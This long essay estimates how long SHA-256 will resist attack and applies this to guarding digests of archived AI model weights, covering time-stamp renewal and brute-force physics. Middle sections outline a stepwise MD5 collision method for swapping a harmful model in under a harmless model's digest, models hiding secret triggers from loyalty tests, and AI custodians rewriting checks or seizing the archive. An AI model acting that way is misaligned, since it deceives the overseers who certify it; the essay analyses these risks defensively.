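For the five functions that failed, practical collisions came 4 to 12 years after the first serious warning, with a median of 9 years. The time from a theoretical break to a practical one is a much less useful guide. It was zero for MD4, MD5 and RIPEMD, because the first attack on each came with an actual collision.

Anyone who waited for a theoretical break before giving up MD5 therefore had no notice, while those who heeded the earlier warning had 11 years. According to a message that Kelsey (2004) quoted on a cryptography mailing list in August 2004, cryptographers had been saying "retire MD5" for years because of its short digest and the flaw in its compression function.

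These delays come only from functions that did fail, so they do not show that every function with a warning will fail. Attacks now cover 61 percent of SHA-256's steps, close to the two thirds that counted as a warning for MD4 and RIPEMD, but a step of SHA-256 is not comparable to a step of MD4.

Users have often taken longer to abandon a hash function than cryptanalysts took to break it. Farrell (2014), in the mailing list thread *BLAKE2*, wished somebody would measure this delay but did not expect anyone to. Certificate authorities took about five years after the first collision to stop using MD5, and RADIUS still relies on it after 22. In 2006, NIST told US agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures after 2010, then extended the deadline by three years. Chrome began rejecting SHA-1 certificates 12 years after the theoretical break, and the last approved uses will end nearly 26 years after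 it.

Delay in replacing a broken hash function is sometimes harmless. In 2007 the file-copying program rsync still used MD4, 12 years after the first MD4 collision. Aurora saw no danger in that, because only trusted users with no reason to attack the system could add files.

According to *Hash Function Lifecycles and Future Resiliency* (Johnson, 2005), a hash function usually takes years to design and analyze and often decades to deploy, and people go on using it passively after it is retired, for example to check old signatures. An archived digest belongs to this period of passive use. Its owner made it once, and everyone who checks it later depends on a function that may have been out of favor for decades.

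### Three estimates for SHA-256

Practitioners have tried to estimate a single lifetime for hash functions. Aurora put the useful lifetime of a popular one at around 10 years. Leichter (2014), in *BLAKE2*, suggested a maximum of about 15 years, or 12 if people wait three years before relying on a new design. ianG (2014), in *BLAKE2*, objected that SHA-0 brought the average down, and Leichter replied that he was considering only "the best of the best". SHA-256 has now lasted 25 years, so his maximum was too low.

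A better method also includes the functions that have not failed. *simple guidelines to using message digests* (ianG, 2016) borrows the formula for a cricket batting average, which divides a player's runs by the number of times the player was out. It divides the total years that 13 pre-SHA-2 functions had lasted, 158, by the 11 functions it counts as out, which gives about 14 years. Statisticians use the same calculation to estimate a constant failure rate.

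If failure means a practical collision, the eight functions in the table have had 5 failures in 137 years of combined service, or one every 27 years. This average is higher than ianG's mainly because the three survivors account for 73 of those years. At this rate, the chance that SHA-256 survives another t years is e^(−t/27.4), which is 2.6 percent for 100 years and about one in 7 × 10^15 for 1,000 years.

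Five failures are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. The usual 95 percent range runs from one failure in 84 years to one in 12. The chance of surviving 100 years could be as high as 31 percent or as low as 0.02 percent, even if every other assumption is correct.

The second estimate uses only the nine designs that Wilcox-O'Hearn lists from 2000 or later: SHA-256, Whirlpool, RadioGatún, BLAKE2 and the five finalists of the SHA-3 competition. By 2026 they had a combined 175 years of service with no known practical collision. With a failure rate of r per year, the chance of no failures in that time is e^(−175r), which drops below 5 percent once r exceeds 3/175, or 1.7 percent a year. If 1.7 percent is the upper limit, SHA-256 has at least an 18 percent chance of lasting another 100 years and at least one chance in 27 million of lasting 1,000. The record is also consistent with a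 failure rate of zero, so it gives no upper limit on how long SHA-256 could last.

The third estimate needs only the function's age. In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed that someone who comes across a thing at a random moment has an even chance of being in the first half of its existence, so it has an even chance of lasting at least as long again. In general, something that is a years old lasts t more years with probability a/(a + t). For SHA-256 this is

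25/(25 + t),

which gives 20 percent for another 100 years and 2.4 percent for another 1,000.

Gott came to the idea of predicting how long something will last from its age when he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969 (Caves 2000, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*). The wall was eight years old, and he gave it an even chance of standing for between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

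### Why the estimates differ

If the failure rate is constant, SHA-256 has a 2.6 percent chance of surviving each century, however many it has already survived. Its chance of surviving ten centuries is therefore 2.6 percent raised to the tenth power. Under Gott's rule, its chance of lasting another 100 years grows with age, from 20 percent now to 56 percent if it reaches the age of 125.

The two approaches can be joined in one formula. Suppose that each function does have a constant failure rate, but nobody knows what it is. *The Lindy Effect*, an online introduction to such models, explains that surviving longer is evidence of a lower rate. If all rates seemed equally likely at the start, then after f failures in B years of combined service, the chance of surviving t more years is

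(B/(B + t))^(f + 1).

With SHA-256's own record of no failures in 25 years, this becomes Gott's rule. The results for the larger groups are very different:

| Method | Evidence | 100 more years | 1,000 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, treated as known | 5 failures in 137 years | 2.6% | 1 in 7 × 10^15 |
| Constant rate, treated as unknown | 5 failures in 137 years | 3.7% | 1 in 330,000 |
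| Highest rate consistent with no failures | No failures in 175 years | At least 18% | At least 1 in 27 million |
| Gott's rule | No failures in 25 years | 20% | 2.4% |
| Constant rate, treated as unknown | No failures in 175 years | 64% | 15% |

SHA-256's estimated chance of remaining unbroken for 100 years depends mostly on which functions it is grouped with. The chance is a few percent if SHA-256 is like MD5, but may be better than even if it belongs to a sounder generation. For 1,000 years, the highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of about 10^15. The higher estimates depend almost entirely on the possibility that the failure rate is close to zero. Twenty-five years without a failure is too short a record to distinguish a rate of one failure per 1,000 years from one per 10,000.

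Gott's rule deserves no special weight here. Caves points out that it would give a woman at her 50th birthday party a one in three chance of living past 150. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) explains that the argument about a random moment works only for someone who does not yet know the thing's age. Once the age is known, a prediction depends on the lifetimes one expected beforehand, and Gott's formula follows only from expectations that favor no particular time scale.

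Hash functions may well have a typical lifetime, since the five that failed did so at ages between 5 and 22 years. But SHA-256 has already lasted longer than all of them, so their lifetimes are an uncertain guide to how long it will last. The 20 percent figure is a reasonable guess for someone who does not want to assume that SHA-256 resembles either group.

### Problems with the data

All these calculations treat the failures as independent, which they were not. The five functions that failed all descend from MD4, and cryptanalysts presented practical collisions in three of them (MD5, RIPEMD and SHA-0) in August 2004. The record may therefore contain closer to three separate events than five. The survivors are related too. BLAKE2 is a revision of BLAKE, and Keccak's designers had earlier designed RadioGatún. Johnson warned in 2005 that SHA-256 and SHA-512 were so similar that an attack on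 one might work on the other.

If a new idea broke several modern designs at once, as Wang's did in 2004, their combined 175 years of service would be little better as evidence than the 25 years of SHA-256 alone. This is a good reason to prefer the lower figures in the table to the 64 percent.

Calendar time is also a poor measure of how hard people have tried to break a function. Aumasson, in *10 years of cryptographic hashing*, found that 5 of the 127 papers at Fast Software Encryption, one of the field's main conferences, were on hashing from 2000 to 2004, compared with 44 of 135 from 2005 to 2009. Burr (2006), in *Cryptographic Hash Standards*, wrote that the attacks on MD5 and SHA-1 had set off "a kind of feeding-frenzy" among cryptographers.

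MD5 lasted 12 years partly because few people were attacking hash functions, while SHA-256 has spent most of its 25 years under much closer study, which counts in its favor. RIPEMD-160's 30 years are less impressive because, as Aurora noted, it had received comparatively little scrutiny. According to the Keccak Team, researchers have written more papers on Keccak than on any other unbroken hash function, so its 18 years may be better evidence of security than RIPEMD-160's 30.

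Aurora observed that a hash function's popularity builds confidence in it but also motivates researchers to break it. If SHA-256 became the usual way to certify valuable AI models for centuries, more people would have reason to attack it than in the past, so its record would understate the risk.

Secret attacks can make a function's real lifetime shorter than its public one, but never longer. Flame's makers had such an attack on MD5, and the NSA probably had one on SHA-0. Leichter noticed that ciphers and hash functions the NSA had adjusted tended to last longer, which suggested to him that the agency knew things the public did not. That is some reason to trust SHA-256, which the NSA designed, but also to think the agency might be the first to learn how to break it.

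AI makes calendar time an even worse measure of how much cryptanalysis a hash function has faced. If AI systems did ten years' worth of today's cryptanalysis every year, the next century would contain 1,000 years' worth. Gott's rule would then give SHA-256 a 2.4 percent chance of surviving 100 calendar years and about a 0.25 percent chance of surviving 1,000. This speedup is hypothetical, but collision attacks on SHA-256 did advance unusually fast in 2026.

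Faster research could also show sooner whether SHA-256 will last. If it resisted several decades of intense attack by much more capable systems, that would be far better evidence of lasting strength than its first 25 years. Today's estimates can't account for the effect of faster research because nobody knows how many good ideas for attacking hash functions remain to be found.

### A lesson learned, or a pause?

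Wilcox-O'Hearn offered two explanations for why no prominent hash function designed since 2000 had failed. Perhaps designers learned between 1996 and 2000 how to make hash functions that resist collisions, and the modern ones will never break. Or perhaps the 17 years that had then passed were just a hiatus, and someone will eventually discover how to attack them. He thought we could not tell from the past which was right.

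The record is some evidence that newer hash functions last longer, but it is weaker than it seems. The table's six functions from the 1990s had 5 failures in 94 years of combined service. If SHA-256 and SHA-3 were no better, they would still have had about a one in ten chance of getting through their combined 43 years without a failure. For all nine newer designs, the chance would be about one in 11,000, but that figure assumes that the nine are independent and that cryptanalysts have attacked them all equally hard.

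There are also technical reasons to think designers improved. Differential cryptanalysis had only recently become public when the hash functions of the early 1990s appeared, but the designers of SHA-256 and SHA-3 could plan for it.

But not everyone who designed hash functions after 2000 had this knowledge. NIST accepted 51 of the 64 entries in the SHA-3 competition, then narrowed these to 14 and then 5 (NIST 2012). Cryptanalysts found practical collisions in several of the eliminated entries within months. The newer designs in Wilcox-O'Hearn's list have a clean record partly because the competition removed weak candidates before anyone relied on them. Public competitions may therefore explain the improvement as well as better design does, though SHA-256 never went through one.

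The argument that the current lack of breaks is only a pause rests on how the earlier functions were broken. People trusted MD5 and SHA-1 as much as they now trust the modern functions until 2004, when researchers found a better way to use a known technique, and that trust was gone within a year. The modern functions have resisted this technique as people have applied it so far, but that doesn't show they will resist future attacks.

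Designers probably learned something lasting about differential attacks, so a constant failure rate based on MD4 and its descendants is too pessimistic for the next few decades. This lesson matters much less over 1,000 years, because it gives no protection against attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

### Matching a file that already exists

The estimates so far are for collisions, and the record for second preimages is much better. The eight functions in the table have a combined 243 years of service, including the years after their first collisions, and nobody has published a practical way to match the digest of an ordinary file for any of them. From this record, the formula gives a 71 percent chance of surviving another 100 years and a 20 percent chance of surviving another 1,000.

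These figures are just as fragile. Adding Snefru, an old and little-used function that Biham and Shamir broke about a year after it appeared, lowers them to 50 and 4 percent, reducing the 1,000-year estimate by a factor of five.

ianG drew a bold conclusion from the rarity of such attacks. He recommended choosing a modern hash function, guarding against collisions by adding an unpredictable value to the message, and then trusting the function. He saw little reason to build in a way to replace it, since programming errors cause trouble far more often. This is defensible for a system that will last twenty years. Over 1,000 years, even the more favorable estimate for second preimages leaves a four in five chance of failure.

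Aurora thought it wise to plan for a successful attack from the start. She advised having a plan to move to a new hash function every few years if untrusted people can supply the data. Moving can take a lot of work because an archive's owner has to reread every stored file to compute its new digest. Johnson wanted standards bodies to choose a backup for each hash function in advance, preferably with a different design, so that users would not have to wait for a replacement after a break. NIST has since provided a backup for SHA-256 by standardizing SHA-3.

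## A digest for AI weights: who could swap the file

Some writers on AI consider periods much longer than any archive has yet had to last. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that people could use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to build institutions that would pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They use AGI to mean AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. The goals could be anything from democratic decision-making to reverence for a particular religion. The paper claims only that this is feasible, not that it is likely or desirable.

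Their plan requires storing the goals without loss, building AI systems that reliably pursue them, and giving those systems enough power to prevent interference. They consider the storage argument solid but are less certain about the reliability of the AI systems. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, outlines how a dominant power could preserve a constitution this way. The power would train an AGI to enforce the constitution, store copies of the AGI's weights in several places, and periodically reload the original to check that later versions still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution.

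The check works only if the file that the institution reloads really is the original.

### What error correction assumes

Finnveden and colleagues write that digital error correction would make errors in the stored goals extremely unlikely, even over billions of years. A simple scheme shows why. Store every bit five times, and once a day reset all five copies to the majority value. A wrong value can then take over only if three of the five copies flip on the same day. If each copy flips with probability p = 1.5 × 10^-11 per day, roughly the rate for ordinary computer memory, the chance of this is about

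10p³ ≈ 3.4 × 10^-32

for each bit and day, since there are ten ways to choose three copies out of five. A two-terabyte weights file has 1.6 × 10^13 bits, and a million years has about 3.65 × 10^8 days. The chance of even one wrong bit in all that time is about one in five billion. With three copies of each bit instead of five, the institution should expect about four errors.

A fire or an earthquake could destroy all five copies at once, so the institution also needs complete backups in distant places. Suppose it has five sites, each with a 0.1 percent chance of losing its backup each day, and replaces every lost backup within a day. The chance of losing all five on the same day is 10^-15, or about one in 2.7 million over a million years. The scheme stores each bit 25 times and takes up 50 terabytes.

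Both calculations multiply probabilities, which is valid only if the errors are independent. Finnveden and colleagues recognize this, and argue that events causing many errors at once are rare and usually noticeable. They conclude that with enough copies in enough places, only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could destroy the information.

Errors introduced by an attacker are not independent. If an attacker changes the same bits in three of the five copies, the altered version wins the vote, and the next daily reset, meant to correct errors, writes it over the two intact copies. Finnveden and colleagues expect a dominant institution to watch for attackers, but cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about how much control the institution would need.

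Anyone who has the right digest can identify an intact copy of the weights, even if every other copy is forged. A SHA-256 digest is only 32 bytes long, so it is much easier to guard than two trillion bytes of weights. How much protection it gives depends on who might change the file. The table shows how much work each possible attacker would have to do to swap a two-terabyte file, using the best published attacks.

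| Source of the change | Property it must defeat | Work under MD5 | Work under SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random damage | None, but a match is a matter of luck | 1 chance in 2^128 | 1 chance in 2^256 |
| An outsider who replaces an honest file | Second-preimage resistance | about 2^94 | about 2^222 |
| A maker who prepared two versions | Collision resistance | about 2^39 | 2^128 |
| A custodian who can replace the digest | None | Hashing one file | Hashing one file |

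### Accidents and outsiders

Even MD5 is good enough to detect accidental damage. If somebody tested a billion differently damaged copies every second for a billion years, the chance of finding one with the original MD5 digest would be about one in ten trillion. MD5's collisions make no difference here, because they come from deliberate searches, not from accidents such as disk decay.

An outsider is someone who had no influence over the file before its developer published it with a correct digest. To replace the file unnoticed, they need a second preimage. Gibberish would look suspicious in a contract, but altered weights are harder to spot because weights already look like random numbers. The forger could start with a harmful model and keep changing a few unimportant weights until the digest matched, without spoiling the model, but the obstacle is the number of attempts this would take.

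The outsider can keep looking for an attack for as long as the file is in use, so second-preimage resistance has to last that long. A second-preimage attack discovered in the year 3000 would work against a digest recorded today.

### A maker with two models

A dishonest maker has an easier task, because they can choose both files before anyone sees the digest. Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007) demonstrated the danger in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*. A year before the vote, they published an MD5 digest and announced that it belonged to a document naming the winner. They had prepared twelve PDF files with that digest, each naming a different person. They showed ten of them, including files for Barack Obama, John McCain and Paris Hilton, and kept two hidden.

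Giving twelve files the same digest took eleven chosen-prefix collisions. The researchers first made pairs of files collide, then made the pairs collide with each other, and so on until all twelve matched. Each collision took less than two days on one PlayStation 3 and a PC. Each PDF contained only one name, so even a bit-by-bit inspection would not have revealed the names in the other eleven. The PostScript files of 2005, by contrast, each held both texts.

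In *PlayStation 3 predicts next US president*, De Weger (2007) also announced two different Windows programs with the same MD5 digest and wrote that the method worked for any two programs.

An AI developer could do the same with two models. Suppose each has a trillion weights of 16 bits, which makes a file of two terabytes, and the developer uses MD5:

1. Train a harmless model and a harmful one with the same layout, so that the two files have the same length. Their weights can differ throughout.
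2. Reserve a few hundred bytes at the end of each file for weights that do not affect the model's output. Collision data looks random, and random bits can represent absurdly large numbers, so the developer might use the weights for a vocabulary entry that never occurs.
3. Run MD5 over each file up to the reserved space. This gives two unrelated chaining values.
4. Compute a chosen-prefix collision that starts from those two values, and write one half into the reserved weights of each model. The MD5 attacks of 2007 and 2008 needed roughly 200 to 700 bytes, or 100 to 350 weights out of a trillion.
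5. End both files in the same way, and publish the digest with the harmless model.

The published digest now matches both models. Even if inspectors tested the harmless one for years, approved it and permanently recorded its digest, anyone with the harmful file could still swap it in without changing the digest.

Finding the collision would be one of the quickest parts of the job. As of 2009, it took 2^39 calls to MD5's compression function, which a machine making a billion calls a second would finish in about nine minutes. Hashing the two files at 500 megabytes a second would take more than two hours, because MD5 has to process each file's blocks in order, whereas many processors can share a collision search. With SHA-1, the developer would pay about $45,000 at 2020 prices, far less than training two models of this size would cost. With SHA-256, they would need either 2^128 trials or an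 attack that nobody has published.

The dishonest maker could also be a single employee, who would only need to know the rest of the weights and choose the last few hundred bytes before the company publishes the digest. MacAskill suggests that two countries could have AI systems enforce a treaty between them. The country that prepared the weights would have a motive to keep a second version with the same digest. Its rival could not rule this out even if nobody had published a collision attack, because the country could use an unpublished one, as Flame's creators did.

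To swap the file using a collision, the maker must find the collision before publishing the digest. Suppose a developer publishes an honest file in 2026 and a collision attack breaks SHA-256 in 2100. The attack does not help the developer replace the old file, because they would need a second preimage, just as an outsider would. Collision resistance therefore has to last only until the file's digest is published, provided later users can be sure of the date. Otherwise, a forger in 2100 could make a colliding pair and claim that it came from 2026.

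This makes the poor long-term outlook for collision resistance less worrying for a digest made today. That outlook matters more for an institution that keeps using the same hash function for new models in later centuries.

### A custodian who controls the record

Over centuries, the file's custodians, whether people or AI systems, will often have the best opportunity to alter it. If they can also replace the recorded digest, they can change the weights, hash the new file and overwrite the old digest. This takes about an hour for a two-terabyte file and requires no cryptanalysis, so a longer digest or a better hash function would not help. A custodian could also leave the record alone and rewrite the checking program to report a match for any file.

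This danger is hard to avoid in a lock-in scenario, because the dominant institution would control every storage site and there might be no rival to keep an independent record. Finnveden and colleagues would have loyal AI systems supervise each other and use earlier versions to test later ones. But the current systems would also guard the earlier versions. If disloyal systems gained control of the archive, they could replace the original, and every later test would then measure loyalty to the replacement.

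A custodian would find it harder to swap the file without being noticed if other people also had the digest. Stevens and colleagues give a newspaper as an example of a place to publish a digest so that nobody can change it later. The custodian would then have to find and alter every copy that people might consult.

### How much brute force physics allows

If the hash function has no weakness and the recorded digest is genuine, a forger can only try files until one works. Thermodynamics limits how many an ordinary computer can try. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least

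E = kT ln 2

of energy as heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. At 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of empty space, that is about 2.9 × 10^-23 joules. Running a computer any colder would take extra energy for cooling.

In *The Doghouse*, Schneier (2009) quotes a similar calculation from his 1996 textbook *Applied Cryptography*. He found that a year of the Sun's output could take a 187-bit counter through all its values, and that a typical supernova could do the same for a 219-bit counter. These figures cover only the counting. A forger would also have to hash each candidate, and one call to SHA-256's compression function takes on the order of 100,000 single-bit operations. The table uses that number for both functions and assumes that each operation erases one bit at 3 kelvin.

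| Trials | What they would achieve | Energy with one operation per trial | Energy with 100,000 per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^128 | Collision for a 256-bit digest | 10^16 joules | 10^21 joules |
| 2^222 | Second preimage for a two-terabyte file under SHA-256 | 2 × 10^44 joules | 2 × 10^49 joules |
| 2^256 | Preimage for a 256-bit digest, or collision for a 512-bit one | 3 × 10^54 joules | 3 × 10^59 joules |
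| 2^512 | Preimage for a 512-bit digest | 4 × 10^131 joules | 4 × 10^136 joules |

A one-gigawatt power station produces 10^16 joules in about four months, and humanity uses 10^21 joules in a year or two. The Sun will emit about 10^44 joules over its lifetime of roughly ten billion years. Even with one operation per trial, 2^256 trials would take as much energy as about 27 billion Suns emit in their lifetimes. Schneier concluded that brute force could not defeat 256-bit keys as long as computers are made of matter and take up space.

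Physics supports a slightly weaker conclusion. In 2001, a contributor to a cryptography mailing list who signed as Ian objected that reversible computing can use less energy than Schneier's limit. Landauer's limit applies only when a computer destroys information, as an AND gate does when it turns two bits into one. A Toffoli gate keeps both input bits and flips a third if they are both 1, so a computer can always work back to the inputs. According to *Second Thoughts on the Second Law* (2018), computers could in principle evaluate any function with such gates without releasing heat. A reversible machine could hash a candidate, compare the digest, and then run backwards to clear its memory before trying the next one.

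Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) point out in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that such a machine must still erase the errors it makes. To carry out 2^256 hash computations with the energy the Sun emits over its lifetime, it could erase no more than about one bit in every three quadrillion operations. Nobody can build such a computer today, but no known law of physics forbids it.

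To finish 2^256 trials in 1,000 years, the searcher would also need about three times as many processors as the Sun has atoms, if each processor did a billion trials a second.

The energy needed to erase a bit could also fall over much longer periods, as the universe cools. Bennett and colleagues were responding to a proposal that advanced civilizations might be waiting for this cooling before doing most of their computing. In about a trillion years, the background temperature will settle near 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvin. A computer working at Landauer's limit at that temperature could carry out 2^256 hash computations with the energy the Sun now emits in about 13 minutes.

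Bennett and colleagues argue that a civilization would not have to wait, because it could transfer the disorder from erased bits to matter that is not yet in equilibrium, one bit for one bit, whatever the background temperature. They also list practical obstacles to computing in the far future, such as the limits of insulation. None of this endangers a 256-bit digest over a few thousand years, but thermodynamics alone does not guarantee its safety over the trillions of years that Finnveden and colleagues consider.

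Another limit, named after Hans-Joachim Bremermann, follows from relativity and quantum mechanics and caps computing speed at about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram of computer. At that speed, a computer with the mass of the Earth could perform 2^256 single-bit operations in a little over two minutes, but 2^512 would take it about 10^72 years. Adam Goucher concluded from this that 512-bit digests are safe from brute force and 256-bit ones are not. The calculation shows only that Bremermann's limit does not rule out a brute-force attack on 256 bits. Nobody knows how to build a computer that comes near that limit.

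Hal Finney, a cryptographer, made a more concrete estimate for secret keys. He thought robots could perhaps rearrange asteroids into a computer able to search 2^128 keys within 50 years. He thought searching 2^256 keys would be impossible unless the whole structure worked as one enormous quantum computer, and searching 2^512 would be impossible even then.

A 256-bit digest from a function with no weaknesses should therefore be safe from an outsider's brute force for millennia, unless someone builds a quantum computer on that scale. It gives less protection against a dishonest maker, who needs only 2^128 trials to find a collision. Goucher estimated that current chips running on all the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface could compute 10^27 hashes a second. They would take about 11,000 years to make 2^128 trials, so no maker can find a collision this way today. Chips a thousand times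 more efficient, which Goucher took to be Landauer's limit, would take 11 years. A much more advanced civilization could plausibly run such a search.

With a 512-bit digest, even the maker needs about 2^256 trials, and the longer digest adds only 32 bytes to the record. It should withstand brute force for millennia. But the extra length does not remove the risk of a flaw in the function's design, and over that long a time, such a flaw is a much greater risk than brute force.

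### What an unchanged digest leaves open

A digest can show that a file is the one somebody recorded, but not that the model in it was any good. If the model had a flaw or a hidden purpose when its developer computed the digest, the archive will preserve it too.

A dishonest maker might therefore skip the collision and publish a single model that behaves well until it receives a secret signal. Finnveden and colleagues would test an AI's loyalty by simulating important situations, especially high-stakes ones, and watching what it does. They acknowledge that some inputs are easy to recognize but too hard for testers to produce, such as the prime factors of a huge number. A model could contain the number and misbehave only when somebody supplies the factors. To find such triggers, they rely on tools that examine a model's internal workings. As these tools improve, inspectors become more likely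 to find a trigger hidden in the published model, so swapping one file for another becomes more attractive to the maker.

The digest also covers only the stored file. An operator could check that file and then run a different one, or change the weights after loading them into memory. The digest does not cover the software around the model, which controls the model's instructions and what happens to its answers.

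Even if the right weights are running, the system may not keep its original goals. Finnveden and colleagues note that error correction protects stored data and program execution, but doesn't prevent unexpected changes that come from processing data correctly. An AI has to learn about the world to be useful, and what it learns could alter its goals. If the learning changes the weights, they will no longer match the digest, but if the system keeps what it learns in separate notes, the weights will still match even as its behavior changes.

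Reloading the original weights removes what the system has learned since, but somebody must then tell it about the present before it can judge anything. A custodian who cannot alter the weights could still get the verdict they want by choosing what to tell it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest running several copies, informing each differently and letting them discuss the question. The copies could then compare what they were told, but this would help little if one custodian controlled all of it.

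## Keeping a digest trustworthy after its hash function fails

SHA-256 may not stay secure for 1,000 years, but the owner of a digest does not have to rely on it for that long. The owner can move to a newer hash function before the old one fails, record digests from several functions, or keep complete copies of the file and compare them. One kind of hashing uses a secret key, and its security does not depend on how much computing power a forger has.

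### Renewing the digest

In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta proposed a way to prove when a file was created. A client sends the file's digest to a time-stamping service, which returns a certificate that ties the digest to the date. They also suggested that a client could extend a certificate's life by having a better system time-stamp it.

Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, admitted that this does not work. The old certificate contains only the old digest. Somebody who later finds another file with that digest can attach it to the same certificate, and the new stamp will support the forgery just as well as the original. Stamping the file alone fails too, as Haber (2006), in *Long-lived digital integrity using short-lived hash functions*, explains, because it loses the connection to the original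 date. The client has to stamp both together:

new digest = H2(file ‖ old certificate),

where H2 is the newer hash function. If the old function H1 fails later, a forger may be able to match the old certificate, but not the new one. The new certificate shows that the original file and its old certificate already existed together when nobody could have forged the match.

Both stamps must also cover exactly the same data. Al-Riyami and Mitchell, in *Renewing Cryptographic Timestamps*, found a flaw in Haber and Stornetta's 1994 patent on renewal, in which the first stamp covers a message M followed by extra data X, but the renewal covers only M and the old certificate. A forger could exploit the difference as follows:

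1. Get an ordinary stamp on M ‖ X.
2. At renewal, submit the old certificate with a different message, M′. The service receives only a digest, so it can't notice.
3. Wait until H1 has failed badly, then find extra data X′ for which H1(M′ ‖ X′) = H1(M ‖ X).

M′ now seems to date from the first stamp, and the renewal seems to confirm that date. Hashing the same string both times prevents this. For example, if the first digest of an AI model covers its weights together with a settings file, every later digest must cover the same bundle, byte for byte.

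### The procedure in RFC 4998

*Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007) made renewal a proposed internet standard, RFC 4998, for archives that may have to keep signed documents for 30 years or more. An archive hashes each file, joins the digests in groups, hashes each group, and repeats the grouping and hashing until a single digest, the root, remains. A time-stamping authority then dates and signs the root. To prove that a file belonged to this hash tree, the archive needs only the few other digests required to recompute the root from the file. For a million files in a tree that joins digests in pairs, that is 20 digests, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

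If the only problem is the authority's signature, the archive can hash the old timestamp and get a new one for it without opening any files. If the hash function behind the tree is weakening, the archive has to read every file again:

1. Choose a secure new hash function H and compute H(d) for each file d.
2. Compute H(r), where r is the complete record of earlier timestamps for that file.
3. Join the two digests and hash them again: H(H(d) ‖ H(r)).
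4. Build a new tree from the results and get a timestamp for its root.

Anyone who checks the file later follows the chain from the first timestamp to the last, making sure that each hash function was still secure when the archive moved to the next one. Only the newest timestamp has to be secure at the time of the check.

Renewal takes little computing. Rereading a two-terabyte file takes about an hour, so 50 renewals over 1,000 years would occupy one machine for about two days. It is harder to maintain an institution that watches for weaknesses in both hash functions and signature schemes and acts on them. *Post-Quantum Evidence Records with Algorithm Agility (Wathīqa Profile)* (Alhemeiri, 2026) proposes an extension of RFC 4998 that uses a new signature scheme for each link, so that the record survives the failure of any one of them.

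The record also ties the archive to one exact sequence of bits. If engineers convert the weights to a new file format, the old digests no longer match, and someone trustworthy has to certify the conversion.

### Digests in the newspaper

A time-stamping authority could lie about a date or lose control of its signing key. Bayer and colleagues therefore suggested printing a root digest in newspaper advertisements, which libraries would keep on microfilm. Haber and Stornetta's company, Surety, has done this since 1995. In the interview *Genesis of Blockchain*, Haber says the digest appears in a small classified advertisement in the Sunday *New York Times* and depends on every request Surety has ever received. According to Surety's *Our Technology*, a customer can check a file against the printed value without the company's help. The Estonian company Guardtime prints a similar digest every month.

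Copies in libraries around the world protect well against a custodian who controls a single archive, but not against a power that also controls the libraries.

A printed root also proves only that a file existed by a certain date. A developer could timestamp a thousand different models in 2026 and later produce whichever one suited them. To prevent this, the developer must publicly name one digest as the digest of the model. A SHA-256 digest is 64 characters long, short enough to print in its own classified advertisement.

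Printed digests can remain useful after the company that issued them is gone, if users have kept the data that connects their files to the printed value. Guardtime's *KSI Service Disclosure Statement* (2025) promises customers at least two months' notice before the service ends, with instructions for keeping their timestamps verifiable. It also states that the service has not been a qualified time-stamping service under EU rules since June 12, 2025. Newspapers have existed for only about four centuries, so a 1,000-year record would probably have to move to another medium.

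### Fifty renewals in 1,000 years

Suppose an institution renews its digest every 20 years, and each renewal has a 1 percent chance of coming too late. If these risks are independent, the chance that all 50 renewals in 1,000 years come in time is

0.99^50 ≈ 0.605,

or about 60 percent. With a risk of 0.1 percent per renewal it would be 95 percent, and with 5 percent it would be only 8 percent. Over 10,000 years and 500 renewals, even the 1 percent risk leaves less than a 1 percent chance of success.

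Renewing more often does not necessarily help. If hash functions failed at a constant rate and without warning, a newly adopted one would be just as likely to fail next year as an old one. Renewal works because attacks usually give some warning. Haber concedes that this assumption is open to question, but considers it reasonable in practice because attacks on hash functions tend to improve step by step. MD5 and SHA-1 failed this way, but SIKE, the key-agreement method broken within a month, shows that a primitive can fail suddenly.

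RFC 4998 requires renewal before the hash function weakens. But if a file was not crafted to collide with another and nobody can dispute the date of its digest, later collisions do no harm, as Guardtime points out about its own timestamps. The owner of such a file can renew at any time before the first practical second-preimage attack. For example, if the file's MD5 digest appeared in a newspaper in 1995, the owner could still renew it today, 22 years after the first MD5 collision.

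Nobody has published a practical second-preimage attack on any widely used hash function, so 1 percent may be too pessimistic for the cryptographic risk alone. But the figure also has to cover wars, bankruptcies and custodians who forget, and there is no comparable record for those.

### Why a secret break defeats the schedule

Suppose a government secretly learns in 2090 how to find second preimages for SHA-256, and an archive plans its next renewal for 2100. In 2095 the government replaces the archived weights with a forgery that has the same digest. In 2100 the custodian checks the file against the old digest, finds that it matches, and hashes the forgery with the new function. From then on, the forgery matches the new digest and every genuine copy fails the check. If the attack becomes public in 2110, the archive can no longer use its own record to tell which file was the original.

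The government would not need access to the archive. It could combine its forgery with the old record and get a new timestamp for the two together, since the timestamping authority receives only a digest. The genuine file and the forged one would then both have a chain of timestamps that passed every check.

Flame's creators kept their attack on MD5 secret for years, and AI companies are now withholding cryptographic findings too. Gondrom and colleagues foresaw that people might learn of a failure only after it happened. They recommend keeping at least two separate records that use different hash functions and different authorities, each with a different signature scheme.

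### Several hash functions at once

Suppose the archive records both F(M) and G(M) for a file M. To replace M with M′, a forger needs

F(M′) = F(M) and G(M′) = G(M)

for the same M′. One collision in F and an unrelated collision in G are useless. Any pair of files that defeats the combination also defeats each function separately, so the combination is at least as hard to attack as the stronger of the two.

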